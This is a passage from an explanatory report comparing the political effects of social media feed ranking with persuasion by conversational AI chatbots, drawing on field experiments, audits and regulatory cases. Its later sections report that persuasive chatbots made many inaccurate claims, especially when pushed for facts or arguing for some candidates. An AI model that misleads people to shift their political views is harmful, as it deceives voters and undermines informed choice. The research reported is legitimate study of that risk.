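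The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's subtitle that polarization can be reduced "without sacrificing engagement". Participants spent an average of about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook on the computers the extension tracked, so a drop of 0.37 minutes is about 7%, a large loss for a platform. Time on Reddit also fell, by 0.2 minutes a day.

The published figures for all five rankers may describe only the two bridging rankers. They match the estimates for those two almost exactly on Facebook, X and Reddit, whereas the plain average of the five separate estimates would be a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X and a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook. Still, four of the five rankers raised time spent on X, which suggests that X's ordinary ranking was not maximizing time spent on desktop.

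### Experiments with YouTube-style recommendations

Experiments that imitate a video site have found smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reports experiments on a simulated platform with YouTube-style recommendations. A filter bubble is a feed that keeps showing people material that agrees with them. Stray and colleagues group this work with other studies of simulated platforms, whose results they call inconclusive and possibly a poor guide to real ones.

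Researchers control what the site offers in such experiments, so if one-sided video recommendations quickly polarized people, the effect should be easy to see. The limited effects are therefore evidence against the fear that a few one-sided recommendations are enough to radicalize an ordinary viewer. They are much weaker evidence about years of use. People on a simulated site have no established network of accounts, so the experiments leave out the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose for X.

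Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that used bots to estimate the effect of YouTube's recommender, and count it among the work that found little evidence of filter bubbles. A study using bots can measure what a recommender shows, but not whether it changes people's opinions.

### Which outcomes move

The table sets the field experiments side by side.

| Change to the feed | People | Feelings toward the parties | Opinions on issues and news | Use of the platform |
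| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X algorithm switched on, 7 weeks | 1,206 | No detectable change | 0.12 SD more conservative | Engagement up 0.14 SD |
| X algorithm switched off, 7 weeks | 3,759 | No detectable change | No detectable change | No significant change |
| Fewer hostile posts on X, 7 days | 727 | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party | Not reported | No significant change |
| More hostile posts on X, 7 days | 529 | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party | Not reported | No significant change |
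| Five redesigned rankers, up to 5 months | 9,386 | Gap between the parties down 0.027 SD (1.5 degrees) | Not reported | Up on X, down on Facebook and Reddit |

Opinions about current events moved more easily than party loyalties. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from the University of St. Gallen, where one of the X trial's researchers is based, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks of an experiment. Most people had been thinking about which party they prefer for years, but in 2023 they were still forming a view of the Trump investigations.

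What a study measures also affects whether it finds a change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues measured movement to the left or right, so they could detect a shift in the same direction across participants, which the polarization measures used in 2020 would largely miss.

Warmth toward the other party changed when researchers selected posts by content, but selecting them by source has given mixed results. Piccardi and colleagues cite one large field experiment in which more exposure to the other side's views reduced polarization and another in which it increased polarization. A post from the other side may be a reasonable argument or an insult, so a ranker that considers only the source can increase exposure to both.

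The targeted approach also explains why taking content away worked in one X experiment but not in the other. A chronological feed keeps every account the user follows, including hostile ones. Piccardi and colleagues' extension demoted hostile posts from any account, including those the user followed. Switching off a ranker is therefore a poor test of how much its content matters, because much of that content can still reach users through the accounts they follow.

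### Why a similar effect was a null in 2020 and a finding in 2026

The fall of 0.027 SD in the five-ranker trial is about as large as the margin of error on the Facebook feed trials' estimates for affective polarization. Readers took those estimates as evidence that feeds do not polarize, but Stray and colleagues describe an effect no larger than that margin as a success.

Part of the difference is statistical. Stray and colleagues' interval excludes zero by only 0.003 SD, and they judged each outcome by its own p-value. The 2020 team adjusted for the number of outcomes, so its estimate for leaving Facebook (−0.031 SD) did not count as significant. A standard adjustment across the eight survey outcomes in the five-ranker trial would raise the p-value for its polarization result to about 0.09, above the 0.05 threshold. But Stray and colleagues had registered in advance their plan to pool the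 rankers, so they did not pick that comparison after seeing the data.

The experiments also had different aims. The 2020 trials tested whether feeds are a major cause of polarization, and for that purpose 0.03 SD is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. Stray and colleagues asked whether platforms could reduce polarization by changing their rankers, and a small reduction can be worthwhile if the change is inexpensive, reaches everyone and lasts. They also expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker, which is plausible but untested, since it would cover phones and might lead politicians and journalists to write more constructive posts.

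Their comparison with history overstates the effect. They estimate that the thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of growth. But the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, only a little over a year's growth at the rate of 0.021 a year that Allcott and colleagues cite. A recent meta-analysis of other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, most of them single sessions, found an average effect of 5.4 degrees. Those effects may not last, whereas a platform can run a ranker indefinitely.

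## Feeds steered toward a political end

Stray and colleagues built rankers to lower polarization. A platform's owner could use the same method to help a candidate. An engagement ranker can favour one side without anyone intending it, as X's did in 2023, but its lean depends on what users respond to. Someone who wants a political result can keep the feed favouring the same side and concentrate on the places and weeks that matter most.

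A platform's owner can steer its feed toward a political end with a simple change to the ranking formula. In the earlier example with X's August weights, Post A scored 0.10 and Post B 0.17. If staff doubled the scores of posts by Post A's author, Post A would score 0.20 and rank first, although the predictions about the user had not changed. An outside campaign can't edit the formula, but it can run fake accounts that like and share its posts, which may raise the ranker's predictions that real users will do the same. A government could pressure the owner or run such a campaign itself.

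### Facebook's voting message

Two experiments on a platform's power over elections, each covering more than 60 million Facebook users, tested a message rather than a change in ranking. On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, Facebook placed a notice at the top of the feed for about 60 million adult users. It encouraged them to vote, linked to polling places, and showed an "I Voted" button with pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared these users with about 611,000 who saw the notice without friends' faces and 613,000 who saw no notice. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to measure whether they actually voted.

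The notice with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The version without faces did no better than no notice. Users had about ten close friends each, defined as the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook. Each close friend who received the notice made a user about 0.22 points more likely to vote. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting.

From these figures, Bond and colleagues estimated that the notice produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. The direct estimate is cautious in one respect, because it leaves out any effect on users whom the researchers couldn't match to a voting record. If the notice had worked equally well on all 60 million users, the direct gain would have been about 230,000. The estimate for friends is less certain, because the paper's simulations showed that chance alone could have produced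 a figure of up to about 200,000 votes in either direction.

In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already pressing nearly everyone to vote. They found a smaller effect per person but a similar total effect.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
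| Extra votes, direct | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Range implied by the 95% interval | about 10,000 to 110,000 | about 10,000 to 160,000 |
| Extra votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

The 2012 turnout estimate includes people who never logged in that day. Adjusting for them raises it to about 0.35 percentage points, close to the 2010 figure. The raw difference of 0.17 points has a confidence interval that includes zero, and the effect is significant only after controlling for whether each person voted in 2010.

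The 2012 experiment also tested the notice separately from ordinary feed stories reporting that a friend had voted. Neither had a significant effect alone, and only the notice spread to close friends. Jones and colleagues suggest that the stories had to compete with everything else in the feed, though they also lacked the notice's button and link. This may mean that a platform has more power over turnout through a fixed message than through the order of posts.

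Neither experiment favoured a party, but a platform could show such a notice only to one party's supporters. The 2010 total equals about 0.14% of American adults. In a state with 10 million adults, the same share would be 14,000 votes, or perhaps 7,000 if Facebook showed the notice to one side only. Some of those votes would go to the other side, because people have close friends who disagree with them. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

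A notice could also matter in elections that few people know about. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) tested vote reminders in a simulated Facebook feed, with 267 people in each group. The number who had heard of an upcoming special election in their state rose from 55 to 131 among those who saw reminders, and from 44 to 50 in the control group. The study asked people whether they intended to vote but did not check whether they voted.

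### Biased search results and video lists

Experiments on search engines found far larger effects than any feed trial. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published studies in which undecided voters researched candidates on a search engine that listed pages favouring one candidate first. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a 2024 replication, the bias shifted preferences by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. In one of the original experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6% noticed the bias, and those who did moved even further toward the favoured candidate.

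*The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* applied the idea to YouTube, using videos about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the party leaders in Australia's 2019 election. The videos were ordered to favour one man or the other, and the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate rose by 51.5%. At that rate, an even split among 100 voters would become about 76 to 24. On an 11-point scale of preference, the two groups moved by about 0.6 and 0.8 SD. In the X trial, the index of opinions moved by 0.12 SD in seven weeks.

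These percentages do not predict election results. The participants had no settled preference, read or watched material from a single source in one sitting, and stated their choice soon afterwards. Voters in a real campaign hear from both sides for months, and most already favour a party. The reported percentage also makes the effect sound larger than it is, because it measures the rise in the number of supporters, not the share of all participants who changed their minds. Epstein's group has produced much of this research, so replications by other teams would add more than further studies of the same kind.

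The experiments show that order matters when people know little, as in a primary or a local race. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts. It also makes an argument about power that doesn't depend on the size of the effects. A candidate can answer a rival's advertisement with another one, but cannot counter a ranking that only the company controls.

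### How small shifts move a close vote

Suppose a million people vote, half of them use a platform, and 1% of those users switch from candidate A to candidate B because of what the feed showed them. That is 5,000 people. A loses 5,000 votes and B gains 5,000, so the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. In general:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters on the platform × net share of them who switch

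The example depends heavily on the 1% being a net shift. If 1% switch to B while 0.6% switch to A, the margin moves by only 0.4 points. If the 5,000 stay at home instead of voting for B, it moves by half a point. The example also assumes that users of the platform vote as often as everyone else, that they don't influence people off the platform, and that A's campaign doesn't notice and respond. The first assumption tends to overstate the effect when users are younger, and the last when the steering is obvious. Influence among friends could make the effect larger.

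A shift of this size is hard to detect in an experiment. On Allcott and colleagues' vote score, a 1% switch would change the average by 0.02, and their confidence interval for the effect of leaving Facebook extended about that far on either side of the estimate. A trial with nearly 20,000 people would detect such a switch only about half the time. Detecting a 0.1% switch equally often would take a hundred times as many participants.

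Yet 0.1% could decide some elections. Florida's 2000 margin was less than 0.01% of the votes cast. Had half the voters been on one platform, a net switch by fewer than one user in 10,000 would have reversed the result. Many other small influences, such as the weather, could also have reversed it, so the example doesn't show that feeds are especially dangerous. But a platform's owner, unlike the weather, could push in the same direction in every close race at once, without knowing in advance which races would be close.

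None of this establishes that a steered feed would switch 1% of users. The 2020 trials tested feeds that nobody had designed to favor a candidate, and participants in the search and video experiments had little at stake. The share of users a steered feed would switch in a national election is unknown.

### X after July 2024

On 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, Musk endorsed Trump on X. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures from January to late October. After the endorsement, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the other accounts. His retweets rose by 238%, compared with 152%, and his likes by 186%, compared with 130%. Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* describes a second comparison, in which Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning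 ones.

An assassination attempt and an endorsement would probably attract attention without any change to the software, and the rise in everyone's numbers fits that explanation. Musk's larger gain could also come from Trump supporters taking a new interest in him. But his views grew about 50% more than the other accounts' views, while his likes grew only about 25% more, which points toward a boost from the ranker. A boost could produce that gap by showing his posts to people who were less keen on them, though curiosity about a billionaire's endorsement could too.

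Graham and Andrejevic write that nobody can know for sure without access to the company's systems, and X had limited the data they could collect. They do have a precedent from 2023, when about 80 engineers reportedly worked to boost Musk's tweets after one of President Biden's tweets about the Super Bowl did better than Musk's. Musk denied this, but he also posted a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another labelled "Twitter".

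Later evidence on the July date is mixed. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) tracked the reliability of news that users shared on X, using ratings from the company NewsGuard. Among highly connected accounts, the reliability of retweeted right-leaning news fell most sharply on 13–16 July. A random sample of accounts showed no such drop, which is some evidence against a platform-wide change, although the random data were noisy. According to the paper, its data cannot show whether ranking was responsible.

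An audit that autumn found a right-leaning slant but could not determine when it began. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 test accounts from 2 October to 19 November and collected 9.79 million tweets from their "For You" feeds. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning politicians and outlets, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty followed a balanced set, and thirty followed nobody. The left- and right-leaning accounts each received more from their own side than the balanced accounts did. The accounts that followed nobody, which resemble new users' accounts, received a right-leaning mix by default.

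That default could be deliberate, or the ranker could be showing newcomers the most popular accounts, many of which were right-leaning by then. Ye and colleagues found that a few very popular accounts dominated every group's recommendations. Without the same audit from before July, nobody can tell whether the slant was new. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) comes closest to a baseline. It audited Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, just before Musk's major changes, and found that the algorithm had small effects on partisan skew compared with the accounts people followed. The two audits used different methods, so the difference between their results is only suggestive.

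Public evidence shows that visibility on X changed in mid-July 2024, that Musk's account gained more than the comparison accounts, and that new accounts got a right-leaning feed in October. It does not show that anyone changed the ranking to help Trump or that the change in visibility changed any votes.

French prosecutors, who have powers that academics lack, opened an investigation in January 2025 into whether X's algorithm had been used to interfere in French politics. They searched the company's French offices in February 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News. X denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The case has since widened to sexual deepfakes and to Holocaust denial by Grok, Musk's chatbot. When prosecutors escalated it in May 2026, the offences listed in *French prosecutors reportedly escalate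 probe into criminal investigation of Elon Musk* (Davies, 2026) included disinformation but not manipulation of the ranking.

### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

In the Romanian case, outsiders allegedly exploited a feed, with no claim that its owner had changed it. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few expected to do well, came first in the first round of the presidential election. Romanian authorities told the European Commission that bots had amplified massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, as Dumitrescu reports in *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December.

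TikTok has confirmed part of this. It said in an April 2025 report that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanian audiences during 2024, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. It also reported removing more than 5,500 items of election-related content. These are the company's own counts, and they don't show how many voters saw the material or which candidate gained from it.

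The Commission opened an investigation into TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms. Almost two years later, it is still analysing the declassified Romanian files, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. Investigators are examining whether coordinated or automated accounts could exploit TikTok's recommender, how the company handled paid political content, and whether it considered Romania's language and regional conditions. The law requires platforms to assess and reduce such risks, so the Commission could fine TikTok for poor precautions without showing that the campaign changed the election's outcome.

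The Romanian court that annulled the election judged whether the contest was fair and did not estimate how many votes the campaign moved. Estimating that would require something like a comparison group of voters the campaign did not reach, which researchers don't have for Romania. Many voters may have chosen Georgescu for reasons unrelated to TikTok. The case is good evidence that covert networks operated on the platform, and that suspicion of feed manipulation can be enough for a court to annul an election.

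### TikTok's American owners

In the United States the argument has been about who should control the ranker. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban, partly because lawmakers feared that China's government could covertly steer the feed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 on the ground that China could collect Americans' data. It did not decide whether the fear of steering would have justified the law by itself.

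A joint venture led by investors including the software company Oracle took over the American app in January 2026, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The new company said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Critics raised the same fear about the new owners, some of whom are close to Trump. Within days, users complained that videos critical of his administration were not spreading, and the company blamed a power failure at a data centre.

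Outsiders have not proved that TikTok's owners, before or after the sale, steered its feed toward a political end. Ibrahim and colleagues ran experiments with controlled accounts during the 2024 campaign, before the sale, and found partisan skews. Researchers could repeat the experiments to see whether the mix of videos has changed. But a change wouldn't reveal a motive, because a model retrained on different data will recommend different videos even if its owners have no political aim.

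### Who could detect steering

Outside audits can catch a broad slant, such as the right-leaning default that Ye and colleagues found, but they are much worse at detecting narrow targeting. If an owner steered the feeds of 1% of users, perhaps wavering voters in close districts, a random set of 120 accounts would include about one targeted user. Test accounts that follow a few politicians and never click on anything would also be unlikely to look like wavering voters.

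Published code helps only a little in detecting political steering. It should show any multiplier attached to a named account, but outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes, and X still withholds some of its models. The best evidence would be internal, such as logs of ranking changes, A/B test results, and records of which users saw which posts.

Platform data has become harder for outside researchers to get in recent years. X withdrew free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. By contrast, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers two routes to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. One covers public material such as posts, likes and shares. The other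 covers internal records, including what individuals saw and the results of tests on the algorithm, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données* (2026). Researchers need a national regulator's approval to see the internal records.

The second route could in principle reveal steering, but it is slow and new. Most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most requests. It had not yet used its power to demand data when the law firm Matheson wrote *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, some time after February 2026. A platform can also seek changes to a request and go to mediation before it hands over any data, so an audit of an election could easily finish long after the winner has taken office.

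Enforcement on public data has gone further. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the law, partly for obstructing researchers. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of applications to X in which no researcher had received direct access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will provide free access, screen researchers faster and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically. X has six months to carry this out and must then submit an outside audit. The EU's advisory board judged the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

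X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* quotes an American official who accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". A regulator that investigates a platform for steering its feed may therefore also face opposition from the platform's home government, particularly if the alleged steering helped that government win election.

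The Commission has shown it is willing to challenge the design of a feed's ranking system. On 6 November 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the law by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Its suggested remedies include dropping viewing time as a signal and relying more on users' stated preferences, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). TikTok rejects the finding, which concerns mental health, not politics. The Commission can demonstrate a rabbit hole from what the feed recommends to test accounts, but to prove that an owner steered the feed politically, it would also have to show why the ranking changed.

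Even internal records don't fully solve that problem, because the platforms produce them. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official quoted in Alliancy, acknowledged that researchers will have to check the records against other sources, such as advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents.

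## Conversational AI persuasion and generated feeds compared with ranking

An owner who steers a feed can only promote posts that someone has already written. If nobody has made a good case for a candidate, the feed can't show one to an undecided voter. A chatbot such as ChatGPT doesn't have this limit because it writes the message itself.

### Choosing a post or writing a reply

Suppose a campaign wants to win one user's support for a new railway. A ranker can search a few thousand candidate posts for one that favours the railway and that this user is likely to read. If the user scrolls past it, the ranker learns only that the post got no response, not that the user objects to the cost. A chatbot can learn about the objection because the user types it. It can reply with figures about the cost, and if the user then says the route would destroy a wood, it can address that too.

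Feed ranking has an advantage over chatbots in getting people's attention. Participants in the Facebook trials saw more than 250 posts a day without anyone asking them to, whereas a chatbot needs people who are willing to discuss a particular topic, such as a railway.

A system can also write several replies and rank them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a system that drafted at least 12 replies at each turn of a conversation. A separate model predicted how much each draft would change the person's opinion, and the system sent the draft with the highest score. A feed ranker selects posts in a similar way, but uses predicted engagement instead of predicted persuasion.

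Ranking the drafts raised agreement by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale for two open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, but by only 0.6 points for commercial models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for ranking to help much. A feed ranker chooses from a more varied pool because millions of people write the posts.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

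The ranked drafts were one of many variations in the study, which *Science* published in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults had text conversations with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a stance on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect, measured as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, averaged 9.4 points across all the variations.

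The table shows how much each change added. The starting values come mostly from the version accepted by *Science*.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added by it (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, both by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ranking draft replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (projected) |
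| Ranking draft replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Information about the user | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The gap must come from the later stages of training, which developers don't describe in detail. A company could therefore make its chatbot considerably more persuasive without building a bigger model, and possibly without intending to.

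Personal information added less than half a point, whereas a feed ranker is useful only because it predicts what each user will do. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots will persuade mainly by exploiting a profile of their target. But the finding covers only information given to the model in training or before the conversation, and a chatbot without a profile still responds to the person's objections.

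The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The researchers checked 466,769 claims using a language model with web search, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut the accurate share to 62%, from 78% under a different instruction. The researchers also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who started out opposed by 26.5 points. It would make 22.1 checkable claims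 per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate. The average variation made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of asking models for many facts, and they don't seem to be why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, suspects a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. Ranking posts by engagement similarly promotes hostile ones as a by-product.

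Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found in two American studies of controversial issues that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Other teams have also found that tailoring adds little, but some have found that conversation helps. Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about three points, so a study could easily miss a gain of that size.

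### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move than opinions about policy. *Nature* published trials by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues, in which chatbots were used to campaign in three national elections, on the same day that *Science* published the study of 707 issues. For the American trial, Lin's team recruited 2,306 citizens about two months before the 2024 vote and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*, describes a three-round conversation. Lin's team told the chatbot to stay respectful and factual.

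The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. According to Waldron, the shift toward Harris was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar trials with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The US effects may have been smaller because Americans had been arguing about Trump for nine years and fewer of them were open to new information. In the X trial, too, views on current events shifted more than feelings about the parties.

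In The Star's *Studies* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, Rand said that roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish respondents and about one in 25 American respondents changed their answer about how they would vote. He added that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

As in the policy trials, chatbots that could not use facts were much less persuasive. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand thinks this reflects the models' training data. An owner who wanted an even-handed chatbot would therefore need to do more than give it the same instructions for both sides.

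The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. The warning makes the shifts more surprising, but the participants had also agreed to hear the argument. Suspicion of the speaker seems to matter too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when it tried to correct misconceptions about economics if people perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot that belongs to a platform with a known political lean might therefore persuade opponents less than the Canadian and Polish results suggest.

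### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can beat people who are good at persuasion, comparing models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader. Four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person discussed one of ten British policy questions with a human or an AI, without knowing which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

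| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at key moments in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their results was not statistically significant. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

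The AI lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words, with a delay of about 92 seconds. It normally replied within a second and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This supports the earlier finding that the number of claims drives persuasion, although the limit changed the length, speed and content of the messages at once. The chat software also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which probably slowed the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and the advantage might shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can absorb 294 words in a second.

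The extra claims did not have to be true to persuade people, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The result may not carry over to larger donations or to votes, because the stakes were small and people had only just received the money.

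### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants from all four experiments again. About two-thirds of those in the three policy experiments responded, most of them ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision four and a half months later. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

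Earlier trials followed up after a month, when 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 British trials and about a third remained in the American election trial. If an effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The 2026 trials found about 14%. The interval runs from about 3% to 26%, and the models and issues differ, but the figures suggest that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. If the effects of feeds fade in the same way, no single decay rate would describe them, and a trial that ended after a few weeks could not separate the temporary part from the lasting one.

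### Persuasion trials beside feed trials

In the table, "paid to attend" means that researchers paid people to take part in a session built around the message. Payment for answering surveys or keeping a setting doesn't count.

| Treatment | Length of exposure | Paid to attend? | Outcome and unit | Effect at the end | Effect later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three altered Facebook feeds | 3 months | No | Affective polarization, SD | Below 0.03 | Not reported |
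| X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | No, but paid to keep the setting | Political opinions, SD | 0.12 | Not reported |
| More hostile posts on X | 7 days | No | Warmth toward the other party, degrees out of 100 | −2.5 | Not reported |
| Five redesigned rankers | Up to 5 months | No | Affective polarization, SD | −0.027 | Not reported |
| Facebook's 2010 voting notice with friends' faces | 1 day | No | Turnout, percentage points | 0.39 | Does not apply |
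| Chatbot for the opposing candidate, US | 3 rounds of messages | Yes | Candidate preference, points out of 100 | 3.9 (Harris), 1.5 (Trump) | About a third after 1 month |
| Chatbot for the opposing candidate, Canada and Poland | One conversation | Yes | Attitudes and voting intentions, points out of 100 | About 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-4.5 on a policy issue | 9 minutes on average | Yes | Agreement, points out of 100 | 10.5 | 36–42% after 1 month (GPT-4o) |
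| AI on a policy issue, 2026 | 14 minutes (median) | Yes | Agreement, points out of 100 | 12.9 | 1.9 after about 10 months |
| Human on a policy issue, 2026 | 14 minutes (median) | Yes | Agreement, points out of 100 | 7.3 | 0.4, not detectable |
| AI fundraiser | 10 minutes (median) | Yes | Donation from £1, pence | 21.3 | Not detectable after 4.5 months |

The effects are reported in different units, so comparing them requires converting to standard deviations (SD). If opinions on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 to 30 points, the AI's 12.9-point effect is 0.43–0.52 SD, about four times the effect of switching on X's algorithm. The 1.9 points that remained after ten months are 0.06–0.08 SD, a little over half the X effect. Nobody has measured how much of the X effect would remain after ten months without the feed.

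The trials also measured different outcomes. In the chatbot trials, a chatbot argued one side of a question, and researchers then asked people about that question. In the Facebook trials, researchers changed the mix of posts on every subject and asked about general attitudes, such as warmth toward the parties. A chat about the railway would probably change someone's view of the railway far more than their feelings about the party that proposed it. The Facebook trials also compared a changed feed with a familiar one, so both groups still saw political posts, whereas only one group in the chatbot trials heard the argument.

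The biggest difference is that people use feeds without being paid to. Feeds move their opinions little, while the chatbots moved opinions a lot among people who had agreed to a paid session. The average effect on a population is the share of people who take part multiplied by the average effect on those people. If 2% of voters would spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with an AI, a shift of 12.9 points among them would move the average across all voters by 0.26 points, falling to 0.04 points ten months later. The Facebook estimates were below 0.03 SD, and an effect of that size would be 0.75–0.9 points across everyone who used the feed. The chatbot would have to reach 6–7% of those users to match that, even on the day of the conversation.

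Participants in the 2025 British trials could have left with their full fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average, so money was not their only reason for staying. But they had already chosen to do a survey, unlike someone scrolling through videos. Rand describes getting people to engage with a chatbot at all as a high bar, and Hackenburg and colleagues call it a critical bottleneck.

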